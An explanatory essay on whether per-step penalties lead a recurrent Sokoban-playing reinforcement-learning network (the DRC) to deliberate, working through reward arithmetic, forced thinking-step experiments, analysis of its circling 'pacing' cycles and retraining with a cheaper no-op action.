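# Do per-step costs teach recurrent reinforcement-learning agents to deliberate before acting?

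## When a step of thinking is worth its cost

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. Designers often add a per-step cost, a fixed negative reward for every step regardless of what the agent does, usually to make it finish quickly. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the field, describe a robot that gets −1 for each time step it spends in a maze, which encourages it to escape as fast as it can.

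A neural network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a penalty of 0.1 per step sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes anything. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined the network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and concluded that the circling gives it extra time to compute. If they are right, training by reward alone has taught the network to deliberate, meaning that it delays acting and uses the extra steps of computation to improve a later choice. Whether that is strange depends on how much reward the network loses by delaying a step and how much it can gain from a step of thinking, and both can be estimated.

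### Rewards, values and memory

A run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, and in most work each reward shrinks with distance. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.97, a reward on the thirtieth step is multiplied by 0.97²⁹, or about 0.41. The value of a situation, V, is the agent's expected return from that point on, given its current behavior.

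Discounting and a per-step cost both favour haste, but they work differently. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting. The robot has no reason to hurry, since every escape earns the same reward however late it comes. Either a discount factor or a per-step cost would give it a reason. Another of their exercises shows that in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward shifts the value of all states by the same amount, so it changes no preference between them. A per-step cost therefore has an effect only where the agent can end the episode and so stop incurring the cost.

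The Sokoban network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from reward alone, without being given or separately trained on a model of how the world changes. In the version used here, the network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of V. Training makes an action more likely in similar circumstances when the return that follows exceeds the estimate, and less likely when it falls short. Training doesn't reward planning directly, but it favours a few seemingly wasted steps if they tend to precede better results and discourages them if they only reduce reward.

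A wasted step can only help if the network carries something over from it. A feedforward network computes its action from the current observation alone, so it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same board. A recurrent network carries an internal state, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. This state can hold unfinished computation as well as memories of things no longer in view, so it can be useful even in a puzzle where the whole board is always visible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who designed the network's architecture, write in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that deep feedforward networks could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single step, but cannot store its partial results for the next one.

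Their architecture, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), stacks layers that keep the spatial layout of the board in their hidden state, and it runs the whole stack several times per step. The DRC(3,3) has three layers, each run three times, so one step performs nine layers of computation in sequence. Six extra steps add 54 more, all building on the earlier computation.

More recent work supports the idea that computation accumulates in this way. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents with and without a carried hidden state, at roughly equal computation per step. The recurrent agents stopped benefiting from extra layers at two to four layers. Agents without recurrence were still improving at sixteen layers under the largest budget, but scored worse throughout. The team then trained probes, simple models that extract information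 from a network's internal state, to predict each recurrent agent's upcoming moves. A four-layer agent started with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and performed almost identically. Anokhin and colleagues treat this as consistent with the shallower agent finishing its planning across steps, though a comparison of two agents probably can't support a much stronger claim.

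They also point out that such computation often needs no extra steps. For example, an agent walking down a corridor towards a box can refine its plan as it walks. The deliberation that matters here is when the agent takes steps it did not otherwise need.

### Sokoban and its rewards

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are final. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. Walking without pushing only changes the player's position, and the player can always walk back. Mistakes are therefore concentrated in a few moves, and waiting before one of them doesn't change how hard the puzzle is.

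Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It has no action for standing still. The rewards are:

- −0.1 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- +10 for finishing the level

If the agent has not finished, an evaluation episode stops after 120 steps and a training episode stops at a random point between 91 and 120 steps. The discount factor is 0.97.

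The scheme comes from Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who give a reason for each part. An agent acting at random would almost never solve a level, so the box rewards supply guidance along the way. The penalty for removing a box stops the agent from collecting +1 over and over with the same box. The step cost is there "to encourage agents to finish levels faster". None of this was meant to reward thinking. (In the appendix of Guez and colleagues the step cost appears as −0.01, although they say they follow the 2017 scheme. The difference turns out to matter little for the calculation below.)

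### The price of one step

Suppose the agent stands somewhere with value V and spends one step that leaves the board unchanged. It pays the cost c now, and everything it was going to earn arrives one step later. Its value becomes −c + γV, so the loss is

V − (−c + γV) = c + (1 − γ)V.

The first term is the per-step cost. The second is the value lost by delaying future reward, which is larger when the agent can expect more reward.

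Textbook theory assumes that the agent has already worked out the best action. Under that assumption, the agent should never wait, because the best action depends only on the state of the world, the board is in full view, and a step that returns to the same board can only lose reward. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) drops the assumption by defining a larger decision problem, in which each state combines the state of the world with the state of the agent's own planning computation. The agent can advance the computation only by choosing a no-op, an action reserved for idling and thinking, and the costs of thinking and acting are measured in the same units. The value of computation is then the difference in expected long-run cost between acting on the current plan and thinking for another step, and the agent should think when this difference is positive.

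The same pairing fits a recurrent network, with the hidden state as its planning computation. After a detour the board is the same and the hidden state is different. Call the value with the improved hidden state V′. The detour pays if −c + γV′ is more than V, that is, if

V′ − V > [c + (1 − γ)V] / γ.

In Sokoban most of what thinking can improve is the chance of solving the level. If solving is worth D more than failing, one step has to raise that chance by at least

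[c + (1 − γ)V] / (γD).

For k steps in a row the price is c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + (1 − γᵏ)V, and γᵏD replaces γD underneath.

Artificial-intelligence researchers made similar calculations long before anyone trained a DRC. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2013), which dates from the early 1990s but went online two decades later, describes a simulated robot that loses 1 for every step before it reaches its goal. The robot moves around an office floor with places, such as stairwells, that it could fall into and not get out of. Dean and colleagues estimate the value of k steps of planning with almost the same formula: k discounted step costs, plus the discounted value of the improved plan, minus the value of carrying on with the old one. In this version, the robot keeps moving while it plans. Dean and colleagues, like Lin, give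 the agent a rule for deciding when to think, whereas the DRC received only rewards.

### A worked example

The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from any of these papers. It uses the rewards and discount factor above. Suppose an agent solves 75% of levels, close to the 76.6% that Taufeeque and colleagues report for their network on medium-difficulty levels. A solved level ends at step 30, the median solution length in the training set, with boxes reaching their targets at steps 8, 15, 22 and 30. In a failed level, the agent places boxes at steps 8 and 15, but by then it has made a push that leaves the level unsolvable, and it wanders until step 120.

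In the solved level, the agent earns 6.54 in discounted reward from boxes and completion and loses 2.00 to step penalties, for a return of 4.54. In the failed level, it earns 1.46 and loses 3.25, for a return of −1.79. The difference between solving and failing, D, is 6.33, and with a 75% chance of success the expected return, V, is 2.96. One step of delay reduces the expected return by 0.1 + 0.03 × 2.96, or 0.19, so it must raise the chance of solving by 3.1 percentage points to break even. Six steps reduce it by 1.05 and must raise the chance by 20 points, from 75% to 95%.

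Without discounting the picture changes a good deal. A solved level is then worth 14 − 3 = 11 and a failed one 2 − 12 = −10, so the prize for solving is 21. Six steps cost 0.6, and a gain of just under 3 points covers them. (Slightly over 2 points is enough if one allows for the time limit, since a doomed level ends at step 120 whether or not the agent waited.)

| Discount factor | Per-step cost | V | Prize for solving, D | Gain needed from 1 step | Gain needed from 6 steps |
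| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.1 | 2.96 | 6.33 | 3.1 points | 20 points |
| 0.97 | 0 | 5.27 | 5.07 | 3.2 points | 21 points |
| none | 0.1 | 5.75 | 21 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| none | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The example is crude. It gives a return of 5.75, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues report an average of 4.52 on medium levels, apparently undiscounted, so real medium levels probably take longer than 30 steps. Cutting the failed run to 91 steps, the shortest limit used in training, lowers the discounted prize by only 0.12.

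To break even, a six-step wait would have to raise the share of levels solved by about twenty percentage points. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced their network to wait six steps at the start of medium levels, the share it solved rose by only 4.7 points. By the discounted sum above, waiting like this on every level would gain about 0.25 in reward and lose 1.05. There is even less to gain on the ordinary levels that the network trained on. It already solves 99.3% of comparable test levels, so thinking can add at most 0.7 points. A policy of always waiting would therefore lose reward, and training would probably remove it.

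Waiting only on some levels can increase reward, because delay loses less reward where the agent is likely to fail. On a level it is certain to solve, each step of delay loses 0.24 and gains nothing. On a level it is certain to fail without more thought, V is −1.79 and each step of delay loses less than 0.05, so six steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of solving from zero to 5%. If all of the 4.7-point gain comes from the quarter of levels the agent would otherwise fail, the gain within that quarter is nearly 19 points, against the 5 needed. The same six steps that lose reward when taken on every level can therefore increase it when taken selectively. To be selective, the agent needs some internal sign that its plan is not ready, and it needs that sign before it makes a push that makes the level unsolvable.

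Thinking is also more worthwhile in Sokoban because the board doesn't change while the agent thinks. Lin tested his method in a grid world where wind blew the agent away from its goal as it thought, so the best policy involved very little thought. In Sokoban, waiting incurs only the step cost and discounting. The benefit is that the agent can avoid an irreversible push. Preventing a mistake it could easily undo would hardly be worth six steps.

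### Despite the cost or because of it

None of this implies that the per-step cost teaches the agent to think. "Deliberation despite a cost" means the agent takes extra steps to think because their benefit exceeds their cost. "Deliberation because of a cost" is a stronger, causal claim that the agent would deliberate less if the per-step cost were lower and everything else stayed the same.

A higher step cost can encourage thinking, even though it penalizes each pause more, because it also penalizes failure more. In the undiscounted example, the gain of 21 from succeeding consists of 12 from boxes and completion, plus 9 from avoiding 90 more steps in a level the agent can no longer solve. Lin observed the two effects separately in a grid world where he could set the costs of thinking and acting independently. Simple strategies that planned a lot did well when the cost of thinking was low,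 and also when the cost of acting was high. In Sokoban, raising the step cost raises both costs together.

Which effect is larger depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the step cost discourages waiting: a pause needs no gain to justify it at zero cost, but half a point at a cost of 0.1. With γ = 0.97, the two effects almost cancel. The break-even gain for a one-step pause is 3.2 points at zero cost, 3.1 at a cost of 0.1, and 2.7 at a cost of 1. On these numbers, an agent's impatience comes mostly from the discount factor, and the step cost barely affects whether a pause is worthwhile.

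The formula describes the agent's incentives and assumes its abilities are fixed. Training under a different cost might change those abilities, for instance by producing a network that finds shorter solutions or plans more within each step, and the formula doesn't account for this. Testing whether step costs teach agents to deliberate would require training otherwise identical networks at several step costs, including zero, with the same discount factor, and measuring how much each one deliberates.

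A single network that pauses under a single per-step cost can support only the claim that it pauses despite the cost. The cost still helps researchers interpret the pauses, whatever its effect on the agent. When steps are free and rewards are undiscounted, an agent may pause for no reason. If steps have a cost or rewards are discounted, each idle step loses reward, so if idle steps persist through two billion steps of training, either they bring a benefit that offsets the loss or training failed to remove them.

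## Forced waiting makes a Sokoban agent better

An idle step can only offset its penalty if the network computes something useful during it. Guez and colleagues tested this in 2019 by making trained networks stand still for a few steps at the start of each level and counting how many levels they then solved. The share of medium-difficulty levels solved rose by about five percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues later found nearly the same gain in a network they had trained themselves.

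### Inside one step of the DRC

In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the board arrives as an image with one pixel per square, and the colour of the pixel shows whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the player. The network then does the following:

1. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into a list of numbers for each square. A convolutional layer computes the new numbers for a square from a small patch around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board.
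2. The encoded board goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory. Each layer also receives the output of the layer below.
3. The stack runs twice more on the same encoded board. Each run is called a tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick.
4. After the third tick, a small fully connected network with 256 hidden units reads the whole grid. It outputs a probability for each move and the estimate of V.

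The memory in the second item works like that of an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent design. At every square a layer stores a memory c and emits an output h. Guez and colleagues give the update as

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here g is the new content the layer might write. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the result to pass on. The layer computes all four from 3 × 3 patches of the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. Each of the three layers stores 32 values for c and 32 for h at each of the 100 squares, so the network carries 19,200 numbers from one step to the next.

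A 3 × 3 patch reaches only the neighbouring squares, so information about a distant wall would need many layers to arrive. As a shortcut, the network takes the maximum and mean of each channel over the whole board after each tick, mixes them, and supplies the result to every square at the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

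In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and the experimenter discards its move. Because every tick uses the same weights, a thinking step repeats the same procedure for three more ticks, starting from where the last one left off. If that procedure improves something gradually, more ticks should help.

### A network that cannot use the extra time

For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep feedforward network in which each block adds its output to its input. It has nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters, compared with 1.29 million for the DRC(3,3). Making it wait would change nothing because it is feedforward. Both networks trained for two billion steps on the ordinary levels, and the table shows the percentage of unseen levels each one solved as training progressed.

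| Training steps | DRC(3,3), ordinary levels | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 95.4 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 18.6 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 93.1 | 66.6 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 95.4 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 | 59.4 |

The ResNet nearly catches up on ordinary levels but finishes 17 points behind on medium levels, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The two networks differ in many ways besides memory, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Anokhin and colleagues made a tighter comparison using a simpler kind of layer, where the only architectural difference was one extra connection from the end of one step to the start of the next. Agents with that connection again stopped benefiting from extra layers sooner.

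Memory alone isn't enough either. Guez and colleagues trained a fully connected LSTM, which has a hidden state but flattens the board into a single list and loses its layout. After a billion training steps, it solved 74% of ordinary levels, while their ResNet solved 96% and DRC(3,3) solved 99%.

### Up to ten steps of standing still

For the waiting test, Guez and colleagues took five trained networks and ran each on the same 5,000 medium levels. They overrode the first moves of every episode with up to ten no-ops and then let the network play normally. There was no further training. The DRC networks gained about five points, and a single-layer fully connected LSTM gained nothing. The LSTM also has a hidden state to update while it waits, so having one is evidently not sufficient. (It was a much weaker player too, which makes it an imperfect control.)

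Guez and colleagues counted the gain as evidence of planning because they define planning by behavior alone. They propose that a planning agent should generalize easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given more time to think. Many other definitions require an agent to consult an explicit model of its environment and look ahead, but Guez and colleagues object that this would exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

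The DRC(3,3) did well on the other two tests. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with a 33.5-point gap for the smaller DRC(1,1). When the agents were trained with four boxes and tested with seven, the solve rate fell by 3.5 points for the DRC(3,3) and 18.5 points for the DRC(1,1).

A behavioral definition of planning is easy to test, but it doesn't specify what the network computes internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same behavior. For instance, a network that gradually improved its estimate of which single push is safe would also benefit from waiting, even if it never represented a sequence of moves. The improvement with extra time shows that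 useful computation continues after the first step, but determining what kind requires examining the hidden state.

Waiting probably helps more on the medium set than it would on levels of similar difficulty chosen another way. To make the set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped at every step, so it could not carry computation from one step to the next. They then generated new levels and kept those that it failed ten times in a row. These levels are still a sensible place to look for a benefit from waiting.

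### Which levels change

Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of each architecture and picked one DRC(3,3) for close study. It solved 76.6% of medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six. More steps brought no further improvement, and beyond sixteen the success rate dropped slightly. Standing still for six steps raised the success rate on medium levels by about three quarters as much as the network's second billion steps of training, which added 6.2 points.

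Thinking steps also improve two other networks, the DRC(1,1) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained and a DRC(3,3) that Bush and colleagues trained separately for 250 million steps.

The net gain hides a good deal of movement in both directions:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
| --- | --- |
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a better return | 18.98% |
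| Solved both times, with a worse return | 5.26% |

Newly solved levels outnumber lost ones by three to one. Among levels solved both times, better returns outnumber worse ones by a similar ratio. Subtracting these groups from the 81.3% leaves about half of all levels, which the network solved with the same return both times. This suggests that the thinking steps were not penalized, since a penalty of 0.1 per step would have lowered the return by 0.6 on any level where the network then played exactly as before. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of waiting when waiting is not penalized.

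Taufeeque and colleagues describe three levels in which thinking steps have different effects. In the first, the network without thinking steps nudges one box to the right, then pushes a second box towards its target and blocks the way for a third. After six thinking steps, it places the second box first, which leaves room for the others. In the second level, the network succeeds either way, but without thinking steps it moves back and forth several times before it starts to push, while with them it goes straight to the first box. In the third, thinking makes the network finish later because it starts with a different box and has to backtrack.

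Extra thinking helps most on levels whose shortest solutions are long. The benefit is much less clearly related to how hard a level is for A*, a standard search algorithm, as measured by the number of positions A* examines. The network may therefore solve levels rather differently from A*.

The right amount of waiting also varies from puzzle to puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on collections of puzzles outside its training data, many of them larger than 10 × 10, after adapting its output layers to fit. Most collections showed some benefit from two to four thinking steps and none from more. In a set of 61 small levels made for children, two steps raised the number solved from 53 to 57. These are the best results from several settings, so they slightly overstate the effect. The network needed 128 thinking steps to solve one large level. It could solve another with anywhere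 from zero to sixteen steps, but failed with 32 or more.

### Placing the first box too soon

Taufeeque and colleagues compared when each box reached a target on levels that the network solves only with thinking steps. Without thinking steps, the first box arrived about four steps too early, and much earlier than the network's average over all levels. With six thinking steps, this mistake went away. The network seems to fail some levels because it places an easy box too soon and blocks the rest of the level.

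The DRC(1,1) shows the same pattern in more detail. When it gets thinking steps, it places the first three boxes later and the fourth one sooner, so it finishes the level faster even though it starts collecting rewards later.

Taufeeque and colleagues call such a network impatient, and suggest that impatience may be rational when every step is penalized. The suggestion is reasonable, but the network probably acts before it has worked out that the early push ruins the level. If it had already worked this out and pushed anyway for a quick reward, six more steps looking at the same board should hardly change its move, but they do.

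Acting early can be a good policy, since waiting on every level loses more reward than it gains. An agent that cannot tell which levels need more thought earns more reward by acting without waiting, even though it fails some of them.

The per-step cost is less clearly responsible for the agent's haste. The total cost depends on how long the episode lasts, so placing the first box early reduces it only if the level also ends earlier. Discounting does reward an early box directly. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 1 at step 8 instead of step 12 is worth about 0.09 more at the start of the episode. One would expect the observed haste from discounting alone.

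### The effect over the course of training

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested saved copies of the network from different points in training. They measured the planning effect as the share of levels solved with eight thinking steps minus the share solved with none. The effect appeared within the first 70 million steps, less than 4% of training. It then kept growing on hard levels, which Guez and colleagues had filtered using a stronger network, but shrank on medium levels.

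The agent learns to use extra time early in training, even though every step is penalized, and it still has this ability after two billion steps. This is fairly strong evidence that a per-step cost doesn't prevent a network from learning computation that continues across steps. It provides little evidence about whether the cost encourages such computation, because the cost was the same throughout.

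Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the decline on medium levels as a sign that training discourages the planning effect once levels become easy. They suggest that the network needs less thinking on those levels and that it learns to take the time it needs by itself. Either change would reduce the benefit of forced waiting even if the network planned as much as before, because the measure captures only what additional steps contribute.

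The decline may also be partly due to the network having fewer failures left to fix. It failed 52% of medium levels at 100 million steps and 23% by the end. If thinking steps fixed the same fraction of failures throughout, their effect in percentage points would fall by more than half. The network still fails more often on hard levels, so thinking steps have more failures to fix there. The published curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

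### Waiting on command

Several later projects vary how much computation agents get. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues prove that agents allowed more computation can perform better, even in tasks where they can see the whole situation. This fits with the finding that forced waiting helps in Sokoban. Their agents, however, use the same number of computing steps in every situation, much as a DRC(3,3) always runs three ticks.

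In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) let the number of loops vary. Their Sokoban agent runs one block of layers repeatedly on the current board until its action probabilities change by no more than a set threshold, with a limit of sixteen loops during training. On levels it solves, it uses about six loops when one push remains and more than ten when nineteen remain. On levels it fails, the number of loops is not meaningfully related to the number of pushes remaining. Stopping early saved computation, and the agent solved about as many levels as a version that always ran sixteen loops.

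This is closer to an agent that thinks when it needs to, but the designers wrote the rule for when to stop thinking. The loops also happen between moves, so they use no game time and incur no step cost. The agent therefore never has to weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the delay in reward.

In the DRC experiments, too, the experimenters decided whether, when and for how long the network would wait. An agent could gain 4.7 points from six forced steps and still never pause voluntarily. It might be unable to detect that its plan is unfinished, or losing reward when it paused might have trained it not to. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied also cannot choose to stand still, so it would have to walk somewhere and come back to gain time before its first push.

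## The agent walks in circles before pushing a box

In normal play, the network sometimes does this. Taufeeque and colleagues trace the robot's route in one of the levels mentioned earlier, which the network solves with or without thinking steps. Without them, the robot walks to a square labelled y, goes up to target c, comes down to another square, z, returns to y and goes to z again before starting on the boxes. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to box A, which the shortest solution also places first, and finishes sooner.

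The detour moves no box, and every step of it incurs the step penalty. But it gives the network more time to compute, since the network computes as much during a step of walking as during a thinking step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behavior pacing and hypothesize that the network learned it to compute for longer before committing to a push.

### Counting the cycles

To test the hypothesis on more than a few hand-picked levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a definition that a program could apply. They looked for cycles, which are runs of steps that start and end with the robot and all the boxes in the same positions.

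Cycles often overlap. If the robot steps left, right, left and right again, it returns to its starting square after two steps and again after four, and to the square on the left after three, so these four steps contain several cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues merged all overlapping cycles, which makes this example a single four-step cycle.

The definition describes what the agent does, regardless of why. The robot can't pull boxes, so most cycles probably consist of walking alone. On one training level, however, the network pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts another box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. If the boxes return to an earlier arrangement, this also counts as a cycle, even though it is unlikely to be a pause for thought.

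On medium validation levels, the count after merging was 13,702 cycles. The validation set has 50,000 levels, so if the count covers all of them, there is about one cycle for every four levels, and at least 72% of levels have none. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) wrote that the agent paces "on occasion". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, says that it "often" pauses before acting. "On occasion" seems closer to the count.

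Most cycles start within the first five steps of a level. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 slide deck by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives a median start at step 4 and a mean of 8.3. The mean is higher because a minority of cycles start much later.

We would expect this timing if the network were pacing, because computation is most useful before the first irreversible push. The timing is weak evidence by itself, though, because the network has also had the least time to form a plan at the start of an episode. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probes' training data for this reason. The network might wander early on only because it does not yet have a settled plan.

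### Waiting before the first move

If the network walks in circles to gain time to think, it should do so less when it has already had that time. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore forced it to take thinking steps at the start of medium levels, then let it play and counted the cycles in its first five moves. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles.

When the robot makes its first move, the board is the same in both conditions and only the network's hidden state differs. Most early cycles therefore depend on how much the network has already computed, rather than on a fixed response to the level's layout, such as a habit of circling whenever the robot has open floor around it.

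The smaller DRC(1,1) also starts levels with cycles, and thinking steps remove about 60% of them. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of its cycles are accidental, which would fit with its weaker planning. Alternatively, each thinking step may help it less. The DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per step, so six thinking steps add six layers of computation, compared with 54 in the DRC(3,3). Some of its remaining cycles might disappear with more thinking steps.

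Every level gets the same six thinking steps at the start, whether or not the network would have cycled on that level, and the count covers only cycles in the first five moves. If the thinking steps merely postponed a cycle until the tenth move, the count would treat that cycle as removed.

### Replacing a cycle with thinking steps

A more precise experiment works on individual cycles, wherever in the level they occur:

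1. Let the network play normally and find a cycle, N steps long.
2. Return to the moment just before the cycle starts.
3. Force N thinking steps, so that the robot stands still for as long as it would have walked.
4. Let the network play on, and compare its moves with those it originally made after the cycle.

In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length on the training levels.

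In both versions the network updates its hidden state for N steps, so the amount of computation is the same. If the cycle ended on the square where it began, play also resumes from the same board. Only the observations during those steps differ, showing the robot either moving from square to square or standing still. If the walk itself were important, for instance because standing next to a particular box helped the network work out what to do with it, the later moves should often differ between the two versions. In most levels they didn't, so the walking appears to be largely unnecessary.

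Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the network still cycled after it had waited. In 82.39% of cases, it started no new cycle in the N steps after the thinking steps. Each test begins where the network was about to cycle, so the figure without thinking steps would be zero. Waiting without walking was therefore usually enough to prevent an immediate cycle.

In the N steps after a real N-step cycle, the agent cycled again in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 17.6% after standing still. Taken at face value, this would mean that walking helps the network in a way that waiting doesn't.

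At least part of that gap probably comes from the way cycles are merged. If the robot finishes a cycle and then steps back onto one of its squares with the boxes unmoved, it creates an overlapping cycle, and the two are merged into one longer cycle. A separate cycle can follow only if the robot first leaves all those squares, so the 98.8% is high partly because of this merging. The figure for thinking steps gets no such boost, because any cycle that follows them lowers it.

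Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe the same result more strongly in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for a general audience. They write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared", and that this confirms that the network uses cycles to formulate a plan. But the measurement covers only the next N steps. For a two-step cycle, N is two, so a cycle that started on the third move would not count.

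The larger difficulty is that the experiment shows what can replace a cycle, but not why the network cycles. Giving the network more time should prevent a cycle if the network needs that time, but also if it is merely undecided between two routes and a few more updates of the hidden state settle the matter. Replacing long cycles with only one or two thinking steps would help distinguish these explanations. If one step prevented a ten-step cycle as reliably as ten steps did, the network could hardly have needed the other nine.

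### Cycles that remain

After six thinking steps, about a quarter of the early cycles remain. When thinking steps replace a particular cycle, the agent soon starts another in about one case in six, and in up to 40% of levels its moves change at some point in the next 30 steps.

The changed moves are the weakest evidence against the pacing hypothesis. Two runs count as different if even one move differs, although the agent may only have placed two boxes in the opposite order and solved the level just as quickly. The hidden state is also never quite the same after a walk as after a wait, and a small difference could determine which of two equally good moves the agent picks.

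Merging may also add some mismatches. If the agent walks from one square to the next, back, and forward again, the overlapping cycles merge into a three-step run that starts on the first square and ends on the second. An agent that waits for three steps instead is still on the first square. It has to take one more step before its path can line up with the original, so a strict comparison would count the two runs as different from the start.

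The agent may still walk in some cycles because it needs more time than the thinking steps provided, since the right amount of waiting varies by level. Taufeeque and colleagues regard at least some of the remaining cycles as accidental, meaning the agent wandered and happened to return to an earlier position.

Other cycles occur when there is nothing left to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent cycles until the time limit on levels it has already made unsolvable. It can't give up or stand still, so it has to keep moving. The playable area is 8 × 8 squares and four of them hold boxes, so the robot can occupy at most 60 squares. If it walks for 60 steps without pushing a box, it must return to a square it has already visited, and in a level with many walls it will do so much sooner.

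These cycles can't be preparation for a solution, since none exists, but a program that only checks for repeated states can't distinguish them from cycles that are. The network fails more than a fifth of medium levels, so these cycles could make up a noticeable share of the 13,702, although merging limits this share by reducing a long stretch of aimless walking to a single cycle. They probably also account for some of the late starts that pull the mean up to 8.3, and for some of the cases where the agent cycles again after thinking steps, since no amount of thinking would give it a useful move.

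The early cycles are therefore better evidence for pacing than the total number of cycles. Most of them start before the agent has had time to make the level unsolvable, and six thinking steps reduced their number by three quarters.

### How training could produce pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute pacing to two opposing pressures in training. Thinking first leads to more reward on levels where a hasty push would be fatal, but it only delays the reward and adds penalties on levels the network can already solve. A network trained on both should learn to think only when it helps. They call this a meta-strategy because it governs when the network plans rather than which boxes it pushes.

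Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random, so it often steps away from a box and comes back before pushing it. If such a detour tends to improve the next push, the learning rule described earlier makes detours more likely when the hidden state is similar. It makes them less likely where the push would have been fine anyway.

Even a small benefit can justify a detour. In the worked example from the first section, the shortest possible detour, one step away and one step back, is worth taking if it raises the agent's chance of solving the level from zero to 1.5%.

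Such a small advantage is hard to learn from, because success and failure differ by more than 6 in the same example and the outcome comes long after the detour. But the network trained for two billion steps, which is over 16 million episodes of at most 120 steps each.

This explanation fits the case-study level, but that level can't confirm it. The network solved the level whether it paced first or took six thinking steps. Testing whether pacing prevented a mistake would require making the network push without doing either. It would be easier to check a broader prediction, that early cycles are more common on levels where the network would otherwise make a fatal push and rare on levels where its first plan is already good.

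The explanation also requires the network to detect when its plan isn't ready. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as waiting for a "eureka moment" when it thinks it can solve the level. Neither experiment measures whether the network can detect this. Both show that it cycles less after more computation, which could happen because it detects that its plan is complete or because a more complete plan produces more decisive moves.

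Even if the explanation is right, the step penalty's main role in it is to discourage pacing. The penalty might also encourage pacing by making failure worse, but networks trained with a single penalty can't show whether it does. These networks also had no action for standing still, so they could wait only by walking. If the walking is a substitute for standing still, retraining a network with a no-op should greatly reduce the incentive to walk in circles.

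## Retraining with a cheaper do-nothing action

As part of the same project, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained new DRC(3,3) networks that could choose a no-op. For most of these networks, the no-op carried a smaller penalty than walking. Of the experiments on this agent, this one bears most directly on what a step cost does, because it trains new networks under a changed penalty.

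### Four prices for standing still

The per-step cost was always 0.1 for a move and was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for a no-op, depending on the network. For each no-op cost, the team trained three networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the chance events of training. Training lasted 800 million steps, two fifths of the original length.

Only the networks with a no-op at 0.1 paid a true per-step cost, since the others got a discount for standing still.

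The original network had no do-nothing action, but it could sometimes stay in place. Bush and colleagues explain that if the agent tries to push a box into a wall or another box, neither the box nor the agent moves. An agent beside a blocked box can therefore stand still for the same penalty as a move. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the original network as staying mostly still on one level after it had made the level unsolvable. A no-op with a penalty of 0.1 lets the agent stand still anywhere on the board, and a penalty below 0.1 is also smaller than the penalty for moving.

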